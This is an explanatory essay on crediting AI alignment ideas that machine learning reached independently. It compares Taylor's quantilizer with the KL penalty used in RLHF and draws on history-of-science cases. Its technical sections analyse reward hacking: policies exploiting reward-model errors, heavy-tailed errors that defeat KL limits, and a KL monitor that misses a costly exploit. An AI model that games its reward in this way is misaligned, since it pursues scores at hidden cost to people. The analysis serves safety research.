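# Crediting alignment formalisms that machine learning also reached on its own

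## Why rediscovery makes credit hard to assign

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment researchers develop formalisms, which are mathematical statements of a problem or method, sometimes before any system exists to try them on. Several techniques now common in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, resemble these formalisms. But other researchers developed some of these techniques, or may have, without drawing on the alignment work, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of how much credit that work deserves.

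In November 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, announced a paper by its research fellow Jessica Taylor. The paper proposes an agent called a quantilizer, which, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picks at random from the top few per cent of a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, instead of searching for the single best one. Four years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's language models with a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started from. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds that most implementations of that method now use such a penalty. Does Taylor's paper deserve credit for this practice?

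The case for crediting Taylor's paper is that it came earlier and its idea looks similar, but neither fact shows that anyone at OpenAI used it. Ziegler and colleagues name another source for their penalty: two papers by Jaques and colleagues, one from 2017 that used rewards drawn from music theory and one from 2019 on dialogue. They may have read Taylor's paper without citing it, but a claim that it influenced them needs separate evidence.

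### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward actions that brought more reward. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that controls a heater. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After many trials it comes close to a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

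Language models fit the same scheme with some changes. The prompt is the situation, the reply is the action, and the model is the policy, since it gives every possible reply a probability. The reward is difficult because no instrument measures whether a summary is good the way a thermometer measures whether a room is warm enough. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a reply.

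Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow questions and instructions.
2. They ask people to compare replies, and fit a reward model to the answers.
3. They let the language model produce replies, score the replies with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring ones more likely.

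OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

The third step is the weak point. A reward model only imitates human judgement, and it was trained on a certain kind of reply. Reinforcement learning can push the policy toward very different replies that score well but read as nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text if they optimized even a simple measure of positive sentiment without a constraint. Their penalty was meant to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were still meaningful, and to keep its writing coherent and on topic.

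The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy $P$ and a reference policy $Q$, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the definition is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible output $x$. Suppose there are only two possible replies, an ordinary one and an odd one. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training has moved the policy to 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A policy that had not moved at all would score 0. If the reference policy had given the odd reply only one chance in a hundred, the same trained policy would score 1.61, because the measure bears hardest on outputs that the reference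 policy considered unlikely. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the first example gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. A true distance would come out the same both ways, although practitioners often call the quantity a "KL distance" anyway.

In training, the system maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, where the developers set β. If β is 1, moving from 0.9 and 0.1 to equal probabilities shifts 0.4 of the probability to the odd reply, so it improves the result only if the reward model scores the odd reply more than about 1.3 points above the ordinary one. A larger β increases the required difference.

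Taylor's quantilizer and the KL penalty both keep a search for high scores near a trusted starting point. The quantilizer does this with a cut-off, while the KL penalty lowers the score as the search moves away from that point. A similarity this general could have arisen in several ways.

### Five relations between an idea and a technique

An adopted technique can stand to an earlier or contemporary alignment idea in any of these relations, and each calls for its own evidence.

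- Transmission. The people behind the technique learned the idea, directly or through others, from the people who had it first. A dated route would show it: an acknowledgement in the paper, a shared author, reused code, or correspondence from before the technique appeared. The debt that Ziegler and colleagues state to Jaques and colleagues is an example.
- Common ancestor. Both pieces of work descend from a third, older one. The evidence is a separate route from each of them back to the older work, with no route between the two. Another laboratory that took its penalty straight from Jaques and colleagues would end up with a method much like OpenAI's while owing OpenAI nothing.
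- Concurrent discovery. Two groups reach the idea independently at about the same time. Drafts, code or submission dates can show that each had it before it could have seen the other's. Ziegler and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent work: both groups learned a reward from human evaluations of summaries and then optimized it with reinforcement learning. (That is one party's description, and dated drafts would make it firmer.)
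- Later rediscovery. Someone finds the idea again after a gap, without having learned it from those who had it earlier. Notes or drafts that derive it from other materials would show this, along with signs that the earlier work was out of reach or unread. The natural philosopher Henry Cavendish is an old example. Many of his discoveries were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog at the University of Turku, relates.
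- Mere resemblance, described afterwards as descent. A commentator notices that a working technique looks like an alignment idea and retells its history as if the idea had produced it. The sign is alignment vocabulary that turns up only in accounts written after the technique was in use, with no route to be found in the earlier documents.

The last relation, retrospective relabeling, differs in kind from the others because it is a mistake about history. The techniques may share a common ancestor, one may be a rediscovery of the other, or two groups may only have faced a similar problem. Showing that someone relabeled a technique therefore does not establish where it came from.

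The parts of a technique can also have different histories. The 2019 OpenAI work took its penalty from Jaques and colleagues and its use of human comparisons from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, while competing work on summaries was under way at the same time. RLHF therefore has no single origin when its parts are traced separately, and arguments about credit are more productive when people specify which part they are disputing.

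Alignment research has also borrowed from machine learning. According to Lambert's short history of RLHF, a system called TAMER learned a reward model from people's scores of an agent's actions well before anyone proposed reward models as a general method for studying alignment. In their OpenAI paper, Ziegler and colleagues call reward learning for language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe", so safety was among their stated aims, but they took the paper's KL penalty from work on music and dialogue.

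This makes it awkward to assign credit to "alignment." Lambert also writes that a notion of alignment motivated the invention of RLHF, which is consistent with the older origin of its parts. People who agree on every date and citation can still disagree about credit, because judging by motive gives alignment more of it than judging by where the mathematics came from.

### Priority credit and counterfactual credit

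Priority credit goes to whoever was first. Counterfactual credit is for how much the work changed what happened. People who say someone "deserves credit" often don't distinguish the two, but when a field rediscovers an idea on its own, the earlier work can deserve priority credit and little counterfactual credit.

The usual term for similar discoveries by scientists working independently of one another is "multiples", a name the sociologist Robert Merton gave them in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). His definition includes discoveries made simultaneously or nearly so, as well as those a scientist makes without knowing that somebody else made them years before. It excludes transmission, because a scientist who learned the idea from a predecessor was not working independently.

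Merton thought that multiples, or independent discoveries of the same thing, occur because discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem, whether social needs or developments within the science drew them to it. He noted that this hypothesis was itself a multiple, which writers as different as Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had reached independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases of independent discovery, and Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, report support for Merton's core argument from more than 40 million journal articles.

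The classic example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both worked out in the seventeenth century. They exchanged information about their systems in the 1670s, and that contact later fed a quarrel over credit. In 1699 a Swiss mathematician suggested to the Royal Society that Leibniz had borrowed from Newton. Leibniz hinted in an anonymous review of 1705 that Newton had borrowed from him. The Royal Society appointed a committee in 1712 and published a report, written by Newton himself, in favour of Newton's priority. Historians now accept that they made the discovery independently.

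Newton and Leibniz's dispute was about priority. Counterfactual credit depends instead on what mathematics would have looked like without each man's work. If either had never touched the subject, the other would still have had calculus. Each man's counterfactual credit is therefore the delay his absence would have caused, plus anything his version had that the other's lacked. That may be modest, even though calculus was worth an enormous amount. This method credits most of the value to neither man, so people have proposed other rules for sharing it.

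A discoverer can even have priority and almost no effect on what followed. One contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives Gregor Mendel as an example. Mendel is credited with discovering the laws of heredity first, but his work was neglected and several scientists rediscovered the laws decades later, so genetics might have developed much as it did without him. The same discussion includes a nearly opposite case, Louis Pasteur. Others had proposed speculative versions of the germ theory of disease decades earlier, with scattered results in its favour, but the opening post credits Pasteur with being the first to combine the theory, the evidence and the applications.

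Taylor's paper could be a Mendel case. Suppose it was the first proposal anywhere to hold an optimizer near a trusted distribution. If it never influenced the people who trained language models, even indirectly, it would still deserve no counterfactual credit for their KL penalty. It might deserve credit for other effects, such as changing how other alignment researchers thought.

Counterfactual credit can also be partial. Most often it is for a speed-up, meaning that a piece of work made a technique available sooner, and even small speed-ups can be worth a lot. The LessWrong contributor who offers Mendel also imagines a field that makes one important discovery a year in a fixed order, each worth $1 billion a year from then on. Whoever makes the 2025 discovery in 2024 moves all the later ones forward by a year too, which adds $1 billion every year for as long as the pattern holds. This result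 depends heavily on the fixed order. If the next discovery could not be made until computers got faster anyway, the gain is a single year's $1 billion.

### Who needs the answer

Funders judging a style of research, and not just one result, need to know whether others would have reached its results anyway. MIRI's style was mathematical and far from the machine learning mainstream. A contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* defends it by citing logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to logical statements by computation. The contributor's "best judgement" is that nobody else was close to the result before MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, and this was the main thing that persuaded them that MIRI was doing substantial research. The inference is reasonable if the premise holds, but the premise is one reader's estimate of what other people would have done, and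 a funder would want more evidence than that.

A contributor to the same discussion tells the story of Barbara McClintock, who argued in the 1940s that some genes change position on the chromosome. Most geneticists dismissed her, but the Carnegie Institution gave her a permanent post with no teaching and no need to win over her peers. Molecular biologists confirmed her claim in the 1960s and 1970s. The contributor takes this as a case for backing individual innovators, but adds that some marginalized mavericks, perhaps most, are crackpots. A funder who counts only cases like McClintock's will overrate the policy. A funder who credits a neglected group with every later technique that resembles its papers makes a related mistake, because resemblances are easy to find and the benefits came from other work.

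The likelihood of rediscovery matters to a researcher choosing a problem. According to the opening post of the discussion, a discovery that someone else would have made shortly afterwards probably had little counterfactual impact, so people who want impact should study discoveries that nobody else was near. The post's first example is Claude Shannon's information theory, whose closest predecessor, by the post's account, came twenty years earlier and had none of the core ideas. A reply points out that a discovery may look more solitary than it was, because news travels fast in a connected field and rivals who were close behind may have dropped the work once they heard the result.

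Critics who blame AI laboratories for a technique also need to estimate how much later it would have arrived without them. RLHF made language models more useful, and people who think AI is advancing too quickly count that as a harm. One common defence is that others would soon have done the same work. Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, calls this a dangerous argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, and cites as an example an essay by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF at OpenAI. If RLHF would have arrived six months later without its actual developers, then they brought forward both its harms and its benefits by six months. An advocate who defends them by putting the speed-up near zero therefore can't put it at several years when describing what alignment research has achieved.

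## Deciding whether two techniques are the same idea

Most arguments about credit start from a resemblance between two techniques, and how similar they look depends on how loosely someone describes them. "Seeking high scores near a trusted starting point" describes both Taylor's quantilizer and the KL penalty, but it also describes a cook who makes small changes to a family recipe. A description can also be too strict. If the idea is "choose at random from the top 10% of what a human would do", then a quantilizer that uses the top 20% is a different idea.

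It is more informative to compare two techniques at five levels:

- Problem: what was going wrong, or what did the designers fear would go wrong?
- Objective function: what does the method maximize, and under what limit or penalty?
- Guarantee: what has anyone proved about the result, and from which assumptions?
- Algorithm: what steps does the computer carry out?
- Working system: what did people build, and does it behave as the mathematics predicts?

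A match at one level implies little about the others, so anyone who calls two techniques "the same idea" should say which levels they mean.

### How loose descriptions create matches

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) analyses a search method that predates quantilizers. The method draws candidate solutions from a distribution, evaluates them, shifts the distribution toward the best ones, and repeats. Like a quantilizer, it samples from a distribution and favours the top fraction. But its distribution changes every round and may end up far from where it began, while a quantilizer's reference policy stays fixed because the designers trust it.

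Two techniques can use the same formula to address different problems. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that several reinforcement learning algorithms use KL constraints to keep a policy close to the one that collected its training data, because estimates of each action's value become unreliable when the policy moves away from that data. In RLHF, the constraint is meant to address errors in the reward itself.

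Two techniques can share an algorithm but address different problems. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) describes imitating a filtered, high-scoring part of some recorded behaviour, which is close to what a quantilizer does. The method stays close to the recorded behaviour to make a policy learned from a fixed dataset less variable, not to guard against a wrong goal.

The five levels also help with claims of rediscovery. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes that Mishra and colleagues independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017 as a planning method. They scored policies by their performance in a learned model of the world, and Carey adds that they did not analyse in much detail why the approach worked. By this account, they rediscovered the algorithm and faced a related problem, since a learned world model can be wrong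 just as a reward can, but they did not rediscover Taylor's theorem.

A shared name doesn't show that two techniques are the same idea. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a "quantilising agent" that explores until it has seen every state, then picks uniformly at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. The agent addresses the same problem as Taylor's quantilizer and also chooses at random among good options. But it has no human-like reference policy, and it has a different guarantee, which bounds its shortfall in true reward when few states have corrupted rewards.

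One check is whether the proposed description also covers a technique that everyone in the dispute agrees is different. "Staying near a trusted policy" covers the data-collection constraints that Kwa and colleagues mention, so it is too broad to support a claim about Taylor's paper in particular.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the reference policy takes action $a$. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps the best ones until their values of $p(a)$ add up to $q$, including only part of the last action's probability if all of it would exceed $q$. It then divides the kept probabilities by $q$ so that they sum to 1. With $q=1$ the quantilizer imitates the reference policy, and as $q$ shrinks toward 0 it approaches maximizing estimated utility over the actions that the reference policy might take.

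Under this rule the quantilizer's probability $P(a)$ can never exceed $p(a)/q$. Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$, which the designers left out of the utility function and which is never negative. Multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most ten times the reference policy's, even if its designers don't know which actions are costly or why.

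Suppose the designers know only that costs are never negative and that the reference policy's expected cost is at most some acceptable amount $k$. Taylor also proved that, of all the policies whose expected cost is then guaranteed to be at most $k/q$, the $q$-quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

Suppose a policy takes some action $a^*$ more than $1/q$ times as often as the reference policy does. If the hidden cost lies entirely on that action, with a size of $k/p(a^*)$, then the reference policy's expected cost is $k$ and the other policy's exceeds $k/q$. So a policy that is safe whatever the costs are must respect the cap $P(a)\le p(a)/q$ for every action. To get the most utility under that cap, a policy gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

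Which method gives the best guarantee depends on the assumptions. Carey examined what happens without Taylor's assumptions, treating whatever the designers left out as an "implicit reward" that could be positive or negative. In Taylor's case, this reward can be very bad but not very good. If it can be extremely good and only moderately bad, plain maximization or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If it can be extreme in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

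The bound also weakens over repeated decisions, which MIRI lists among the method's limits. An agent that quantilizes two independent decisions at $q=1/8$ each may choose a harmful pair of actions 64 times as often as the reference policy, while quantilizing the pair as a single decision would keep the factor at 8. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic problem of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable level of risk.

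### What the KL penalty optimizes

In the same notation, with $r(a)$ for the reward model's score, the KL-penalized objective is

$$J(P)=\sum_a P(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{p(a)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$P^*(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(a)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\big(P^*(a)/p(a)\big)$. Substituting this into the objective and cancelling the $p(a)$ terms leaves

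$$J(P)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*).$$

The policy has no effect on $\beta\log Z$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $P=P^*$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that distributions of this "tilted" form are common in information theory and have also appeared in statistics and econometrics.

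The optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, explains how this makes errors in the reward model matter. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, their relative odds after training depend only on the reward model, so if it ranks them wrongly, the trained policy will prefer the worse one.

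A quantilizer's choice among the top fraction of actions doesn't depend on how far their scores exceed the cut-off. This loses some benefit when a very high score is genuine, but limits the damage when the score is a mistake.

Carey warns that methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation can suffer unlimited losses, because they may settle on a single action that the demonstrations almost never contain. The exact KL optimum does better because it keeps its probability spread out. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, it takes no action more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy, so hidden costs are bounded here too. But the bound grows exponentially with $R$ and disappears if rewards are unlimited.

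### The two policies on one example

Suppose an agent has an "exploit", an action that scores 10 points by abusing a flaw in the reward model but has a true cost of 1,000. One good action scores 1 point, all other actions score 0, and only the exploit has a hidden cost. The table compares a quantilizer at $q=0.1$ with the exact KL optimum at $\beta=1.49$, which gives both policies nearly the same divergence from the reference policy. Divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

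| | Reference policy | Quantilizer | KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the exploit | 0.1% | 1% | 42.9% |
| Takes the good action | 10% | 99% | 10.2% |
| Does something else | 89.9% | 0% | 46.9% |
| Average reward-model score | 0.11 | 1.09 | 4.39 |
| Expected true cost | 1 | 10 | 429 |
| Divergence from reference | 0 | 2.29 | 2.30 |

The quantilizer's top tenth contains all of the exploit's 0.001 probability and 0.099 of the good action's 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 gives them probabilities of 1% and 99%, and the expected cost is exactly Taylor's limit of ten times the reference policy's. The KL optimum multiplies the exploit's probability by $e^{10/1.49}$, or about 820, before dividing by $Z$, which is about 1.92. Its expected cost is 43 times the quantilizer's, although a monitor that tracked only the divergence would detect almost no difference between the two policies.

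The KL optimum succeeds by its own standard, since no policy at that divergence can get a higher average score from the reward model. The example also favors the quantilizer, because the highest-scoring action is a disaster. If the 10-point action had been a real improvement, the KL optimum would have chosen it 43% of the time and the quantilizer only 1% of the time.

Comparing at equal divergence is also a choice. Raising $\beta$ to about 4.28 reduces the KL optimum's use of the exploit to 1%, matching the quantilizer. The KL optimum then takes the good action only about 12% of the time, compared with 99% for the quantilizer. This illustrates Taylor's optimality theorem, under which the quantilizer gets more utility for the same worst-case cost.

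Both techniques maximize expected reward while limiting a Rényi divergence. Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how far one distribution has moved from another, indexed by a number called the order. Order 1 is the KL divergence. As the order goes to infinity, the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $P(a)/p(a)$, and limiting that ratio to $1/q$ is exactly the quantilizer's cap. In the example, the infinite-order divergence is 2.30 for the quantilizer and 6.06 for the KL optimum. KL averages over actions, so it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely.

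### The theorem or the advice

One commenter in an online discussion argued that the important contribution of quantilizers was the optimality theorem, more than the advice to keep a policy near a safe one, which a term in RLHF already does. The theorem gives designers a reason to choose quantilization in particular, because they can't do better if they have a policy they know to be safe and know nothing about the hidden costs except that they aren't negative.

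But the same commenter noted that other methods have optimality results too. Exact training under a KL constraint gives the highest expected score for a given divergence. Best-of-n sampling, which draws several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, meets a similar criterion. The commenter added that existing reinforcement learning algorithms have trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and divergence, so in practice they don't satisfy the criterion.

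Taylor's optimality theorem for quantilizers covers harms nobody has described. The KL result is also an optimality theorem, but it concerns the reward model's score and has no term for hidden costs, so a researcher who derived it would not have rediscovered Taylor's theorem. If her contribution was instead the advice, RLHF does include it, but the advice is so general that other people had their own reasons to follow it.

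### Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer

A developer who uses best-of-n sampling draws $n$ replies from the reference model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the top one, with no further training. This is closer to a quantilizer than the KL penalty is, because the method can return a particular reply only if it is among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability at most $n$ times its reference probability. Best-of-n therefore respects the cap of a quantilizer with $q=1/n$, and its expected hidden cost is at most $n$ times the reference policy's. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the same bound in logarithmic form, where the log of the probability ratio never exceeds $\log n$.

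In the example above, best-of-10 takes the exploit 0.996% of the time, for an expected cost of 9.96. It takes the good action 65% of the time, compared with the quantilizer's 99%, because in about a third of cases all ten draws are worthless. It would need about 560 draws to take the exploit as often as the KL optimum does. Best-of-n thus satisfies Taylor's cost bound but does not reach the utility her theorem shows is possible.

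Best-of-n is less closely related to the KL penalty. Earlier papers treated its divergence as exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reports that later proofs showed this to be an upper limit. For ten draws the limit is 1.40 nats, while the true divergence in the example is about 0.90. The paper also cites a result that best-of-n and KL-constrained training are asymptotically equivalent, but shows that best-of-n can be far from the best trade-off with fewer draws. In a case with only three possible outputs, it took about 50 draws to come close. The paper proposes choosing among the draws at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores. This method converges on the KL optimum as the number of draws grows.

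These results measure success by the reward model's own score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, stress that best-of-n depends critically on how good that score is, and find that the softened version suffers less when the reward model is poor. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the weakness to reward models that are accurate only on typical replies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality can rise at first as $n$ grows and then fall. A $1/n$-quantilizer has the same tradeoff, since a smaller $q$ raises both the score it can reach and the harm it may cause.

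### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the law's force depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. Kwa and colleagues, also in 2024, examine how such tails affect a KL penalty.

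A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference policy. Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward.

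Suppose the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 10,000 to one in a thousand adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of a reward above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, the first change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

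If the enormous scores come from errors in the reward model, the measured reward grows without limit while the true value ends up no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

Quantilizers can fail in the same way as KL penalties. Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimization, sampling from the reference distribution on condition that the reward exceeds a threshold. A quantilizer does the same thing, with $q$ equal to the chance of exceeding the threshold. As the threshold rises, sufficiently heavy-tailed errors again leave the average true value where it started. Taylor's bound still holds, because it limits harm and doesn't guarantee any benefit. But switching from a KL penalty to a quantilizer would not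 make a reward model with such errors useful under strong optimization.

To see how likely the failure is in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one of them on 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense also found nothing useful to an optimizer. Producing the best string it found just 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence, for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. The search could not cover every possible string. They also think it likely that real errors depend on quality, which would violate the assumption behind the good result. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

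Later work raises the same concern. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment where an attack on the reward model produced the heavy tails. Under a KL penalty, quality as judged by a separate reward model rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 gave much steadier results. These penalties lie between the KL penalty and the quantilizer's cap, so the results suggest that moving toward the quantilizer's measure helps, though the experiment didn't test quantilizers themselves. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularized learning with light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

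### Where the quantilizer and the KL penalty match

Taylor's theorem concerns costs that a utility function omits, which is nearly the same problem as the reward-model errors that RLHF's developers worry about. If we define the cost of a reply as the amount by which the reward model overrates it, the theorem applies directly to reward-model error, provided the model never underrates a reply. Taylor seems to have seen the connection early, since LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists a January 2016 post of hers that presents quantilizers as a way to avoid Goodhart's law.

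The working systems have less in common. The same LessWrong page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In small experiments, Carey trained quantilizers on recorded play in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, and compared them with plain imitators and with agents that maximized the flawed reward. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks, but clearly beat the imitators only in a hopping-robot task, at $q=0.01$. They did somewhat worse than the imitators in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which Taylor's assumption about hidden costs held.

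Systems trained with a KL penalty don't follow their theory closely either. If developers repeatedly train to the optimum and reset the reference policy to the result, each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds should give the same outcome as one round with penalty weight $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the reward model's scores roughly matched this prediction, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The formula for the optimum can't explain that difference, so the path training takes must matter too.

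| Level | Quantilizer | KL penalty in RLHF | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Costs missing from the utility function | Reward-model errors; incoherent text | Largely |
| Objective function | Expected utility, with a cap on every probability ratio | Expected reward minus β times the KL divergence | In form, with a different divergence |
| Guarantee | Hidden cost at most 1/q times the reference policy's | Highest score for a given divergence; a weak cost limit if rewards are bounded | No |
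| Algorithm | Sample from the top fraction | Retrain the model by reinforcement learning | No |
| Working system | Small experiments | Most RLHF implementations | No |

A claim that the KL penalty came from Taylor's work can therefore be only about the problem and the general form of the objective. Documents showing that OpenAI's researchers knew her theorem would not prove that the penalty came from it, because their method doesn't use it. The theorem is more relevant to best-of-n sampling, which satisfies the cost bound whether or not the people who adopted it had heard of quantilizers.

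## Tracing whether one idea led to another

Taylor's quantilizer and the KL penalty partly match, but showing that one led to the other requires evidence that the idea passed between them through a person, a text or some code.

### Ranking the evidence

The table lists kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. The order holds for typical cases, but a good example of a weaker kind can outweigh a poor example of a stronger one.

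| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A stated debt in the method section | The researchers knew the earlier work and tie a particular part of their method to it | Whether they would have found the idea anyway |
| A shared author | Someone who knew the idea worked on the technique | That this person brought the idea along |
| Inherited code | The developers had the earlier work in hand | That they took anything except the part they copied |
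| Testimony | Conversations, reading and motives that no paper records | Much on its own, if the witness has a stake in the credit |
| A citation in a reference list | The researchers knew of the work by the time they published | That they knew of it when they designed the method |
| Order in time | The later work did not cause the earlier one | Any route at all |

An explicit acknowledgment ranks first as evidence that one idea led to another, because it is specific and because the writers give up credit by making it. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, introduce their KL constraint with the words "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019)", which ties one part of their method to two earlier papers. But a group can also build something independently, find a precedent while writing up, and say out of politeness that it followed the precedent. Dated drafts or the code's history would show which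 happened.

Shared authors are weaker evidence of influence in a small field, where almost any two researchers have a collaborator in common. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes the music work that OpenAI followed. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who co-wrote it, later wrote a paper on reward modelling with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher whom Ziegler and colleagues thank for comments. That paper connects alignment research to the music work, but it dates from 2018, a year after *Sequence Tutor*, so it can't explain anything in it.

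Copied code is strong evidence of influence, but only for the parts that were copied. Ziegler and colleagues took their reinforcement learning algorithm from OpenAI Baselines, a public code library, and left most of its settings at their default values. This proves where the algorithm came from, but not where they got the idea for the penalty, which they added to the reward themselves.

Testimony can fill gaps in the documents, but people remember their own part best and may want the credit. For example, the Royal Society committee's report on who first invented calculus was Newton's own account.

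The sentence around a citation is usually more informative than the entry in the reference list. Jaques and colleagues write that they "take inspiration" from two earlier algorithms, Ψ-learning and G-learning. They describe only "a connection" between their work and a 2008 method for inferring a person's goals from behaviour. All three works appear in the same reference list, but Jaques and colleagues credit only the two algorithms as inspiration.

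An earlier date is the weakest evidence that one idea led to another. Influence requires it, but one of any two independent discoveries also nearly always comes first, and Merton wrote that the history of science records thousands of cases of independent discovery. In a field where independent discovery is common, an earlier date adds very little evidence of influence.

### Lost debts and imagined ones

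Merton also named two opposite mistakes that historians of ideas can make. Obliteration by incorporation happens when an idea becomes so widely accepted that people use it without citing whoever introduced it, and eventually most don't know who did. Cosmologists rarely cite Einstein's original papers on relativity, although their field depends on them. The sociologist Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, applies the idea to Merton himself, who coined "role model" and "self-fulfilling prophecy". Many of his contributions became part of the everyday practice of sociology, which hides how much he influenced it. A historian who counts only citations will miss this kind of influence.

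Adumbrationism is the reverse. Someone who already knows about a discovery reads it into an older text whose writer had no such thing in mind. A reader who knows how RLHF works can easily do this with Taylor's paper. The phrase "stay near a trusted distribution" reminds them of the KL penalty, and they forget that a quantilizer has no penalty to tune.

A missing citation is not in itself evidence of uncredited influence, though people who suspect such influence sometimes treat it that way. The citation would also be missing if there had been no influence, so its absence can't favour either explanation without some reason to expect that a real influence would go uncited. Obliteration by incorporation, in which people stop citing the source of a familiar idea, provides a reason only for ideas that nearly everyone in the field has accepted. Quantilizers were four years old in 2019, and few people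 outside alignment research had any occasion to use them, so if OpenAI's researchers drew on Taylor's idea without citing her, it was not because the idea had become common knowledge.

Names are also a poor guide to an idea's origin. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed the law that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Georges Lemaître, for instance, derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble did. Stigler's law is itself an example, since Stigler credited it to Merton. The law is an exaggeration, but it is useful because people tend to name a discovery after whoever made it widely known.

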